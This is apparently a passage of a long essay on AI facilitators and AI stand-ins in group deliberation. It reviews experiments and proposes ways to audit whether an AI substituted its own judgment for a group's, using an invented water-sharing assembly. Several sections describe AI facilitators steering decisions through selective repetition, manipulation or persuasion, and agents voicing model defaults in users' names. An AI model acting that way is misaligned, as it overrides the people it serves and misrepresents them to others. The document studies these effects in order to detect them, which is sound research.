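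The same experiment shows why a comparison without AI is necessary. People who had only watched a video also turned against facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A shift of opinion after an AI-facilitated discussion may therefore have nothing to do with the AI.

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had 894 people debate a policy, negotiate over money and choose a charity in groups of three with an AI facilitator. For about half the participants, the facilitator followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. For the rest, it followed a single set of 53 rules that a model had worked out from the earlier conversations. In both halves, opinions on the policies moved slightly towards the proposals, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Because every group had an AI facilitator,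 the shift could have come from the AI, the discussion or the background material.

Under one of the learned rules, the facilitator asks questions instead of offering numerical templates that might anchor the group to a figure. Groups with the learned rules reported less friction, and their facilitators wrote 29 per cent fewer words. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the rule also keeps the facilitator from shifting decisions, but it is easy to adopt.

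### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the second charity study preferred having an AI facilitator, and many praised it for making sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because the AI didn't make people's shares of the conversation more equal. Participants also wrote slightly less when it was present, about 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

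The illusion is less general than the name suggests. Inclusiveness came up in 90 comments from people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 from those who preferred the principles-based one, but each group mentioned another benefit more often. When participants rated each round right after it ended, they felt no more heard with AI than without it. The comments may therefore describe what people liked about their favourite facilitator more than how included they felt at the time.

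Counting messages is also an imperfect measure of inclusion, because a member who writes once and changes everybody's mind has more influence than one who writes ten times and gets no answer. Still, other experiments also find that changes in measured participation don't match changes in people's impressions.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
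| Parisi and colleagues | Variance in the number of messages per member: 2.22 without AI, 2.39 and 2.14 with it | Felt heard: 4.5 out of 5 without AI, 4.4 with it |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact: 39% without a facilitator, 61% with AI | No significant difference in how much they felt they had contributed or influenced the decision |
| Vuk and colleagues | No change in how evenly members commented | In the larger experiment, less sense that everyone had a balanced chance to contribute |

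In the city experiment, more people took part but didn't feel that they had, so an organiser who relied on the survey would have concluded that the AI had no effect on participation. With the argument bot, the balance of participation didn't change, but an organiser who relied on the survey would have thought it had become less balanced.

The gap matters most for people who risk something by speaking. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The task materials led the junior to favour a different option from the seniors, who could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that regularly raised counterarguments of its own. In half the groups, the junior could also send the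 AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

Juniors with the private channel, which was meant to protect them, rated their psychological safety at an average of 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors without AI. They also felt less influential, even though they tended to write more. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors knew the ignored message was theirs but couldn't say so without giving up their protection.

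Some juniors feared losing authorship of what they had said. One complained that the AI "conveyed my idea too formally", and another participant wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Others thought the AI made people freer to speak. One participant felt less conspicuous because the AI was disagreeing as well, and a senior thought that a junior spoke up more once the AI seemed to be on the junior's side, though the senior was guessing at how the junior felt. With only 12 juniors using each system, the experiment can't show how common either reaction is.

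Both reactions make sense, because the channel lets people speak without being identified. This may help someone who would otherwise stay silent, but that person loses the credit for the idea and the chance to defend it. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people edit and approve the AI's wording before it appears, which would address the complaint about formality, though seniors could still ignore the message.

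### Which influences leave the decision with the group

An AI facilitator can change a group's decision and still leave it the group's own if the change comes from the members' own facts and reasons. For example, if the facilitator gets a quiet farmer to say what she knows about the irrigation channels, which way the decision shifts depends on what she says and what the others think of it.

New facts and arguments from the AI can also leave the decision with the members, provided they know where the material came from and have time to question it, as with a human expert. Open persuasion is riskier because, although a group can reject the AI's case for 38 units, its members didn't invite a facilitator to take sides, and all five tables will hear the same case. Members could reasonably allow the AI to argue for a figure if they asked for its opinion, or if it also gave the best case for other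 figures.

Selective repetition, unlike an argument, gives the members no reason to prefer 38, so they have nothing to weigh, and they may not notice it. An organiser can limit the problem by having the AI display every proposal in one list, with equal prominence, or by keeping figures out of its messages. A decision reached through manipulation is more clearly not the group's own, because the members' agreement depends on something false.

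The size of the shift also matters. If the AI moves the farms' share from 35 units to 37, the members have still decided most of the outcome, but if it could move the share to any figure between 20 and 50, they would have decided very little.

We can't tell from participants' satisfaction which of these things has happened. In the second charity study, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator and without one, even though the allocations differed. Lee and colleagues found that juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI argued against the seniors (5.08 out of 7) than when juniors had the private channel (3.25). Yet across the whole experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions went the seniors' way.

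A group that an AI facilitator has steered also can't know what it would have decided on its own. Its members may be pleased with the facilitator and with giving the farms 37 units, even though they would have chosen 35 without it.

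## When AI agents speak for absent members

The water assembly's two absent dairy farmers can't correct their AI representative on the final day the way members in the room can correct a facilitator who misreports them. The AI has to respond to proposals the farmers have never seen.

The most detailed record of such agents comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT* how they built the site and what happened in its first 140 deliberations, which involved 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

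### From an interview to a ranking

A Habermolt agent works as follows:

1. It chats with its user and saves what it learns about their values in a written memory, which it uses in every deliberation.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where its memory seems sufficient to represent the user.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name.
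4. It reads all the opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group.
5. It ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks a winner from all the agents' rankings.
6. The user can later edit the opinion, withdraw it or have the agent rewrite it, and the site then recalculates the result.

Users don't need to know about most of the deliberations their agents join. Once a week, the site emails them about the one thing their agent has done that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them about the topic.

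### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were in meaning. A score of 1 would mean the software detected no difference between them.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| Through an outside agent that the user ran | 107 | 0.747 |
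| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of these agents had a substantial memory of their user.

This suggests that the agents are falling back on the model's default opinions. If a user has never mentioned a topic, the agent will probably give the answer the model would give without knowing the user. Opinions based on longer memories were no more varied and, if anything, were slightly more alike. The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, so the uniformity is probably not specific to one model.

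But the comparison doesn't prove it. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who send their agent to a particular debate may hold stronger or more unusual views on it. People who sign up for the site may also agree with one another more than the public does. Habermolt tells agents to open with a clear claim and never hedge, which could explain some of the shared phrasing. These instructions probably don't explain the gap if agents also followed them after an interview. Low and colleagues didn't report what the model writes about each topic with an empty memory, which would have been the most direct comparison.

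### What a profile leaves out

Experiments that compare AI stand-ins with the people they imitate give stronger evidence. Suppose the average member of the water assembly wants 35 units for the farms, one of the dairy farmers wants 45, and her agent answers 36. On a scale from 0 to 70, the agent is off by 9 units, so it would score 87 per cent on a common measure of accuracy. But it has captured only 1 of the 10 units that separate her view from the average.

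Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found this pattern across 164 outcomes in 19 studies. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and had it predict their answers to new ones. Its accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random guessing scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same question averaged only about 0.20.

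Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed most of these data along with three other datasets. In all four, guessing the average of other people's answers beat the AI's predictions. People's inconsistency can't fully explain this, because when participants in one dataset answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of that stable part consisted of views on particular questions, and the AI recovered only about a tenth of it. On questions about which policies people supported, it recovered about a quarter.

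When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between people, the small correlation almost vanished, so the stand-ins did use some information about the individual. But the profiles did not include the person's answer to the question being predicted. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the stable differences that the AI mostly missed. The dairy farmers' agent is in a better position than most because it can draw on what they have already said about water, but it is most likely to go wrong when somebody makes a new proposal on the final day.

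### Whether people check

Habermolt relies on users to catch such mistakes. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions as submitted or may never have checked them.

The few detailed corrections suggest what other users could have missed. Some users toned down claims the agent had overstated, for example by changing the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out. One user rejected a historical argument, but gave up after the agent conceded the point and kept the conclusion in its rewrite. About half of these corrections followed an email that pointed users to risky passages, so users might correct even less without one.

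Correcting an agent's memory also changes only its future opinions. If the agent has already made the same mistake in ten deliberations, its user has to find and fix each one, so users whose agents take part in the most deliberations have the most to correct.

### The same-outcome criterion

Low and colleagues' agents try to express their users' opinions, but an assembly might care more about the result. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that a representative is faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person present. The representative doesn't have to use the same words the person would have used, because many differences in wording don't affect the decision.

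"Equivalent" here means that the participants' expected payoffs are the same. Suppose that with the farmer present, the assembly is equally likely to give the farms 35 or 39 units, and with her agent it always gives them 37. If each member values every extra unit equally, everyone's expected payoff is unchanged. The agent then passes, even though the assembly never gives the farms 35 or 39 units when the agent takes her place.

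Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine. Real participants wrote the opinions, and models wrote some or all of the critiques of the group's draft. The final statement's predicted value to the people replaced fell little or not at all when the models had been trained on other people's critiques, but it fell significantly with models without this training. Another model estimated these values, so the people replaced never confirmed that the result suited them.

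The criterion has a weakness in groups, because one person often makes no difference to the outcome. If the equal cut passes by 20 votes to 10, an agent could vote against its owner's wishes without changing the result. Jarrett and colleagues' definition partly deals with this by requiring the agent to match the person under a range of procedures, including ones where that person's contribution would matter more. In their experiment, though, replacing one person's critique had roughly the same effect on the final statement whichever stand-in wrote it, according to a model used as a judge. They think the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlying critiques.

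Suppose an agent says and votes exactly what the dairy farmer would have, and she never learns what the assembly decided. This meets the same-outcome criterion, but whether she helped to author the decision depends on what she knew beforehand. If she knew about the vote, asked the agent to take part and told it what mattered to her, she is like someone who posts a ballot and dies before the count. She has contributed to the result, although she can't contest it.

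If the agent joined without the member's knowledge, as a Habermolt agent can, her views still influenced the result, so the match between what she wanted and what happened is not just luck. But joint authorship requires an intention to take part in the decision, and she had none. She is therefore not a joint author, even if the agent did everything she would have done.

A perfect agent also creates a problem when it changes its position. Suppose the farmer would have accepted 35 units after hearing a pensioner describe the last drought. Her agent hears the pensioner and votes for 35, while the farmer, who heard nothing, still wants 45. The agent voted as she would have if she had been there, but she may reasonably feel that it voted against her.

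### Delegates, proxies and AI representatives

People relied on representatives long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* contrasts delegates, who follow their constituents' preferences, with trustees, who follow their own understanding of what is best. Jim Slaughter, a specialist in meeting procedure, distinguishes a directed proxy, who can vote only as instructed, from a general proxy, who can use their own judgment.

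| | Elected delegate | Directed proxy vote | AI representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Voters' known wishes, usually in broad terms | The voter names the candidate or option | An interview, from which the agent infers views on new questions |
| Accountability | Voters can remove the delegate at the next election | The voter can choose another proxy or cancel, but not after the vote | The user can correct or switch off the agent, which has no office or reputation to lose |
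| Changing one's mind on hearing others | The delegate hears the debate, but has to go back to the voters before changing position | Only if the voter hears the debate and changes the instruction in time | The agent can respond to arguments, but the user's own view stays the same unless they follow the debate |

A voter who uses a proxy in a British election loses very little. The government's guide *Voting by proxy* tells voters to say which candidate or referendum outcome they want, and East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Proxy vote* explains that they can still vote themselves if the proxy hasn't already voted. Nobody deliberates at a polling station, so a voter who stays away misses no discussion.

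According to the *Frequently asked questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual of meeting procedure, proxy voting is incompatible with the essential characteristics of a deliberative assembly, though a law or an organisation's bylaws can allow it. Even if every member of a board approves a proposal separately, the board hasn't validly approved it, because the members didn't meet to debate it. Wilson (2012), in *Fundamental Principles of Parliamentary Law*, explains that members form the opinion they vote on through face-to-face discussion.

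Edmund Burke made a similar objection to binding instructions in a 1774 speech, published online by the University of Chicago Press. He asked what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion". An AI representative can respond to what other people say, which seems to avoid this objection, but responding may take judgement that its owner didn't supply. If the agronomist revises her estimate of what the orchards need, the agent must either use such judgement or stick to its instructions, as a directed proxy would. The more it responds to the debate, the more the model default can influence what it says.

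Trustees also use their own judgement, but voters can choose them for it, and different trustees have different biases. The same model, with the same biases, could represent every absent member. British law guards against a human version of this problem. According to *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, one person can vote for at most two others, or four if at least two of them are registered to vote from abroad.

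### How many members could stay away

The best argument for AI representatives is that many people would otherwise have no say. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, point out that when the investment company Vanguard let investors choose how their funds should vote, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. They propose agents that notify people of each vote, explain it and accept corrections. They concede that this approach mostly adds up separate preferences, so it is best seen as a complement to deliberation.

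People who try AI representatives are fairly satisfied with them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets for AI safety, using three different methods. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for having an agent represent them, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

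Their own preferred budgets also changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. So being represented doesn't stop people from reconsidering, at least when they see what happened. But the other speakers in every discussion were AI agents. There was also no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the discussion.

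An agent's style can also give its owner extra influence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that the final budget was closer to a person's preferences if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or asked for specific numbers. The underlying model mattered too. Two farmers with the same view could have unequal influence if one had a pushier agent.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes the opposing position that AI should help citizens express and understand views rather than speak on their behalf. The other members also have an interest in this, because if the dairy farmers stay at home, nobody can persuade them or ask them a question that only a dairy farmer could answer.

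How many members an AI could represent depends partly on how close the vote is. Suppose 28 members are present and back the equal cut by 17 to 11. The two farmers' agents can't change the result by voting. But if only 18 members are present and back it by 11 to 7, 12 agents voting against it would defeat it by 19 to 11. That result is fair if the agents correctly reported the views of the 12 people they represent. If they all fell back on the same default instead, the model's default decided the vote against the wishes of most members present.

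The assembly could therefore count the votes with and without the agents. If the results differ, it could suspend the decision until the absent members have read the main arguments and confirmed or changed their votes. The agents would still have influenced the discussion, so the members present should also know which speakers are agents and what each agent's owner actually told it.

Letting agents represent more absent members is defensible when the agents have interviewed their owners about the actual options, and the owners know about the vote and have time to reverse it. It is harder to defend when agents work from general profiles, share one model, or decide questions their owners haven't considered. In either case, a weekly email does little to protect owners if hardly any of them act on it.

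If agents represented all 30 members, no member would have exchanged reasons with another, even if the agents were perfect. The members could still make the agents' plan their own, but only by discussing and adopting it themselves. For two absent farmers, it would be simpler for the assembly to call them before the vote and use the AI to brief them on what they have missed. Robert's Rules lets boards meet by telephone in this way if their bylaws allow it and everyone can hear one another.

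## How to measure whether AI has substituted its judgment

Suppose an assembly has used AI to condense the briefing, run the tables, draft the plan and speak for two absent farmers. Afterwards, nobody who was in the room can tell from memory how much of the plan came from the model. The AI has substituted its judgment if that judgment, rather than the members' reasons and choices, settles what the group decides. Substitution can be partial and can affect some clauses of a plan but not others, so an auditor should estimate it clause by clause.

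The estimate depends on whether the result would have changed if the members had held other views and the AI had stayed the same, and whether it would have changed if the AI had leaned another way and the members had stayed the same. The tool drafted the water plan from the briefing alone, so the plan would have changed with the AI's leaning but not with the members' views, which is complete substitution. The reverse is true of a clerk who writes down the result of a vote.

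Checking whether the outcome changed isn't enough to tell whether an AI has substituted its judgment for the group's. A group with an AI facilitator may decide differently because a quiet member spoke up or because everyone learned a new fact. And a tool that ignores the members' views will still write the plan they would have written if the model's default happens to be the equal cut that most of them want.

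Counting how often the AI gave its opinion is also not enough on its own to show whether it substituted its judgment. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) compared people's decisions about a donation after they talked to a chatbot, talked to another person or got no advice. The chatbots shared more facts and stated their opinions more often than the human advisers, and participants judged them more convincing, but donations did not vary between the three conditions.

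### Separating facts from judgment

An experiment can separate the effect of the facts an AI supplies from the effect of its judgment. The researchers assign similar people at random to three kinds of group, which all answer the same question:

- No-AI groups discuss it by themselves.
- Briefing groups read the facts that the AI would have supplied, then discuss the question by themselves.
- AI groups discuss it with the AI facilitator.

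The difference between the briefing groups and the no-AI groups measures the effect of the facts. The difference between the AI groups and the briefing groups measures what the facilitator adds through its emphasis, summaries, questions and opinions, including any substitution of its judgment for the group's.

Li and colleagues used a similar design, in which people prepared for a discussion by using a chatbot, doing a written exercise or watching an unrelated video. People who did the exercise took slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video. Without the video groups, the researchers could have mistaken the exercise's effect for a moderating effect of the chatbot.

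The hard part is giving the briefing groups the same facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which AI models were instructed to change people's political opinions. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. The exchange itself may explain the difference, but so may the number of facts. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and when told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation, which is more than most 200-word messages could hold.

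Researchers can deal with this by running the AI groups first, listing every factual claim the AI made, and giving each briefing group the list from one AI group. They should leave out the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and if a briefing repeated a false claim, researchers would count that claim's effect as an effect of information.

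Some facilitators have no facts to supply. This was true of the AI in the city experiment, so Alsobay and colleagues compared it with a written reminder to share information. Groups that read the reminder mentioned 1.3 more facts than groups with no help, although this difference could be due to chance. Groups with the AI mentioned 1.6 more than groups with the reminder, so the reminder alone may have achieved nearly half of the AI's effect.

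Researchers who also want to know whether a person would have had the same effect need groups with a human facilitator. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had either a human or a bot partner, and either read paragraphs the partner had prepared or chatted live. Each of the four combinations had 50 people.

The three-group design has two weaknesses. First, the gap between the AI groups and the briefing groups includes the effect of any help the facilitator gave members in sharing what they knew, which isn't substitution. Second, selecting facts takes judgment. If the model supplied a lopsided list, the briefing groups would get the same one, and the researchers would count its effect as information rather than substitution. To catch this, somebody has to compare the list with the full material.

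### The pull toward the model's default

If an AI facilitator is replacing the members' judgment with its own, groups that use it should reach decisions closer to the model's default than groups without it do. Researchers can measure this difference.

Suppose that in another district, no-AI groups give the farms 30 per cent of the water on average and AI groups give them 36 per cent. The model's default, its average output when researchers put the question to it alone many times, is 50 per cent. The AI groups' average is 6 points above the no-AI average and the default is 20 points above it, so the pull is 6/20, or 0.3. A pull of 0 would mean that the facilitator made no difference to the average, and a pull of 1 would mean that the AI groups' average equalled the default.

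Psychologists use a similar measure for individuals, the "weight of advice", which is how far people shift their answer toward advice they receive (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, saw a recommendation and forecast again. They gave a weight of about 0.65 to a recommendation from an "enterprise AI" and about 0.55 to one from a "personal AI" or a human expert. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

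If people commonly move halfway toward advice, whoever it seems to come from, a pull of 0.3 is not extraordinary. But those forecasters knew they were getting advice. Members of a group may not realise that their facilitator has an opinion, so they have less reason to be on guard.

The pull also doesn't show why a group moved. The model may favour the farms because of a fact that would persuade anyone. Suppose the briefing groups in the illustration give the farms 34 per cent. The facts then account for 4 of the 6 points, and the facilitator for the other 2. The briefing groups are 16 points from the default, so the facilitator's pull is only 2/16, or 0.125.

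The measure becomes unstable when the default is close to what groups would choose anyway. In the water assembly, the equal cut gives the farms 35 units and the model's default gives them 38. Because these figures differ by only 3 units, a one-unit error in the AI groups' average changes the pull by a third. If the figures were the same, nobody could calculate a pull, even if the AI were deciding everything.

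### When one model runs every group

If every group used AI, researchers can still compare groups that had different facilitators. Humphreys and colleagues made this kind of comparison in São Tomé and used a simple model to show how the differences they could observe relate to leaders' power.

In the model, a group left to itself would choose a certain option with probability q. A fraction a of the facilitators favour the option and the rest oppose it. A facilitator who dislikes a group's choice can overturn it with probability b, which represents the facilitators' power.

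1. If the facilitator favours the option, it wins when the group chooses it anyway or when the facilitator overturns a rejection. The probability is q + (1 − q)b.
2. If the facilitator opposes the option, it wins only when the group chooses it and the facilitator fails to overturn the choice. The probability is q(1 − b).
3. These two probabilities differ by exactly b. Averaged over all facilitators, the option's chance of winning is p = q(1 − b) + ab.
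4. The variance between facilitators is a(1 − a)b², because a share a of them have one probability and the rest have a probability lower by b. The total variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p).
5. The share of the variation due to facilitators is therefore R² = a(1 − a)b² / [p(1 − p)].

R² cannot exceed b. Because p is an average of q and a, with weights 1 − b and b, and x(1 − x) is concave, p(1 − p) is at least b times a(1 − a). Dividing a(1 − a)b² by p(1 − p) therefore gives at most b. So if leaders account for a third of the variation on a question, they can overturn at least a third of the results they dislike. For São Tomé, chance similarities between meetings make the true minimum somewhat lower.

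A high R² is therefore good evidence that facilitators have power, but a low one is not evidence that they lack it. Suppose groups would choose the option 40 per cent of the time (q = 0.4), facilitators can overturn half of the results they dislike (b = 0.5), and only the share of facilitators who favour the option varies.

| Facilitators who favour the option | Groups that end up with it | Results overturned | Variation due to facilitators (R²) |
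|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 65% | 29% | 10% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

As facilitators come to share a preference, they overturn more results and increasingly push them in the same direction, while R² falls to zero. If one AI model runs every group, all the groups have a facilitator with the same preference, so a is either 0 or 1. The model can raise the option's success rate from 40 to 70 per cent, and researchers who compare its groups only with one another will find no facilitator effect. They would see the effect if they compared those groups with some run without the model.

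### Swapping the model or the prompt

Researchers can also keep the members' contributions the same, change the model or the instructions in its prompt, and see whether the result changes. If the plan gives the farms 38 units with one model and 33 with another, the members' contributions didn't determine the figure.

The difference may have a cause other than the AI substituting its judgment. As in the knockout test, it could be chance, so researchers have to compare it with the difference between repeated runs of one model. The members may also have left the point open, in which case two human clerks would have produced different figures too. When the swap involves a live facilitator, one model may be better at getting people to share what they know.

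The test misses substitution when the models share a default, because the group's decision would then look the same whichever model it used. The AI representatives on Habermolt gave opinions that sounded alike even when they probably ran on different models, which suggests that models could share defaults in practice.

Swapping one AI model for another and comparing the results can miss influence that the models share. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment on individuals in which 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models from different companies. Most discussed policy proposals, and a control group talked about travel. The policy conversations changed people's views relative to the control group, but there was no significant overall difference between the models. Without the control group, the researchers could have concluded that the choice of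 model didn't matter and missed that all six were influencing people.

A shared influence may still be a good one. Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people study an issue, discuss it and question experts. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction in both. This suggests the models may be giving people the kind of information that deliberation does. But they warn that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms. For example, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, while the AI conversations did not.

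The other experiment, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), also included a written comparison. In it, 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. Others first read a fixed text drawn from the same three models. Compared with the readers, users of all three models then put more weight on personal interests such as achievement, and less on tradition and concern for others. The effect was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Comparing the models only with each other would have missed it, because their users all shifted in the same direction.

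The effect had almost disappeared by the next task, so a later measurement would have missed it. If a group votes right after talking to an AI, the AI's influence could affect the vote and be gone by the next morning.

Changing only the prompt is a weaker test, because the model keeps most of its tendencies. When Liu and colleagues switched from their own instructions to the learned rules, groups reached agreement about as often. This is some evidence that the wording had little effect on whether groups agreed, but the comparison can't detect anything the model did the same way under both sets of instructions.

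Swapping models is most informative when their defaults differ. Suppose one model would give the farms 38 units by itself and another 30, and groups that use them settle on 37 and 33. The defaults differ by 8 units and the groups' decisions by 4, so about half of the difference between the models carried over to the groups' decisions. This estimate doesn't need a no-AI group. It also largely avoids confusing substitution with better discussion, as long as both models are equally good at getting members to speak.

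### Missing sources, untouched drafts and missing reasons

Three other signs require no experiment, because an auditor can find them in the records or by talking to members.

An auditor can check for passages that no member's contribution explains. A knockout test may show that a clause would have appeared whatever the members said, but the clause may still be harmless. A legal formula may come from the authority's lawyers, a figure can follow from other figures the members chose, and two members may have settled a point in an unrecorded conversation. This check will not detect substitution if a member repeats an idea that the AI introduced during the discussion. The auditor should therefore search the transcripts, including the AI's own messages, for where an idea first appeared.

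When nobody amends an AI's draft, the members may not have examined it, or it may have accurately recorded what they had already decided. Edits can be trivial, so auditors should count only those that change who gets what, who must act or by when. The organisers can also plant an error, such as 31 units where the members agreed on 35, and see whether anyone notices. They should warn the members beforehand that a draft will contain a deliberate mistake, and correct it before the vote. The warning will make members more careful than usual, so if they still miss the error, they probably miss others too.

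If members can't explain a decision, such as why industry gets 8 units, their own reasons may not have produced it. However, people often struggle to explain policies they sincerely support. Li and colleagues review research showing that people overestimate how well they understand an issue until they have to explain, step by step, how it works. Members of groups that didn't use AI might do just as badly, so the explanations from AI-assisted groups should be compared with theirs.

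This check can also miss substitution, because an AI that supplies a conclusion will usually supply reasons too. Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice kept words and ideas from their particular conversation with the model. A member who has read a fluent draft may be able to recite its argument an hour later, but she will find it harder to answer a new question from memory, such as what she would give industry if the factories could reuse only half as much water. Members who reasoned their way to the 8 units should be able to say roughly how that number would change.

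### How many groups it takes

An experiment needs many groups because groups differ so much from one another. For their charity study, Parisi and colleagues calculated the number with a standard formula:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, which is the average difference between two conditions divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference varies from group to group. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the researchers accept, and is 2.24 when a 5 per cent risk is shared between two comparisons. The value of z₂ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance.

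Detecting a small effect of 0.19 required (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.19², or about 264 groups. The study had 225, which lowers the chance of detecting it to about 73 per cent. In the water example, if the difference the AI makes varies by 5 units from group to group, an effect of 0.19 is an average shift of slightly less than one unit for the farms. Detecting a shift of 2 units would require about 60 groups.

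Even these numbers are optimistic for the three-group design, because the formula assumes that every group goes through both conditions, as in the charity study. A group asked to share the same water twice would remember its first answer, so each condition needs its own groups. Detecting an effect of 0.19 relative to the ordinary variation between groups would take about 527 groups per condition, or nearly 1,600 in all. With six people in each group, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,500 people.

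One assembly is too small to reliably detect the effect that Parisi and colleagues looked for. It produces a single final decision, and its five tables influence one another once they report to the full meeting. Even if the tables were independent and each could work both with and without AI, the formula suggests that five tables could reliably reveal only an effect of about 1.4 or larger, which is seven times the size of that effect. If an assembly compares two AI tables with three others and finds no significant difference, the result provides almost no evidence about small effects.

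Large experiments are therefore a job for researchers and the companies that supply AI facilitators. They could test a facilitator online with hundreds of groups and publish the results for that version of the model and its instructions. An assembly would still have to judge whether results from short online chats apply to two weekends of discussion.

### What a single assembly can check

The drafting stage is much easier to audit than the discussion, because an assembly can rerun its software but not its members' deliberation. If the organisers keep the transcripts, the prompts and the exact version of the model, they can generate the draft hundreds of times in an evening and judge with some confidence whether the AI substituted its own judgment at that stage.

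The most useful test is to change what the members said and see whether the draft changes. The organisers copy the transcripts, edit the copy so that most members favour 30 units for the farms instead of 37, and ask for a new draft with everything else kept the same. If the tool is recording the members' views, it will write 30. If it still writes 37 or 38, the figure doesn't depend on what the members said. Unlike swapping models, this test works even if every model has the same default.

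Before the first meeting, the organisers should also give the model the briefing, without any of the members' views, ask for its default answer, and keep its responses in a sealed file. Asking afterwards may lead to disputes about whether they worded the question to get a convenient answer.

Members can record an allocation on a private ballot when they arrive, after the table discussions and after reading the draft. A figure that first appears after the draft deserves a closer look than one most members had reached the day before. Another ballot a few weeks later would show whether members still hold the view. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained a month later. A return to earlier opinions doesn't prove substitution, though, since people also forget good arguments.

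Auditors can also use a log of the facilitator's decisions. The facilitator that Liu and colleagues built cites the rules it is applying each time it speaks or stays silent, so an auditor can check whether it applies any rule to one side more than the other. The cited rule may not be what produced the message, but the auditor can still use the log to decide where to start reading.

### An audit of the water plan

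In this version of the invented case, all 30 members attend throughout. They vote 26 to 4 for a plan that gives households 25 units, farms 37 and industry 8. Under its last clause, if the supply falls below 70 units, farms keep their 37 and households and industry share the loss. A factory owner complains that the AI wrote the plan, and the water authority asks for an audit.

The organisers had prepared for this by asking the model for its default 50 times before the first meeting. Three of the five tables had used an AI facilitator, and the other two had worked from a written briefing instead. Members had also filled in private ballots before and after the table discussions. The auditor now has three models each write 20 drafts from the real transcripts and 20 from altered ones in which most members want 12 units for industry and want everyone to share any further loss. She also asks each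 member what new fact would make them change each provision.

| Check | Industry gets 8 units | Farms keep 37 units if supply falls |
|---|---|---|
| Model's default | 8 units on average | Same rule in 44 of 50 answers |
| Source in the transcripts | Members debated it at all five tables | One remark: "The trees have to come first" |
| Changes to the draft | None | None |
| Drafts from the real transcripts | Same figure in 58 of 60 | Same rule in 51 of 60 |
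| Drafts from the altered transcripts | 12 units in 57 of 60 | Same rule in 47 of 60 |
| Members who could name a fact that would change their mind | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

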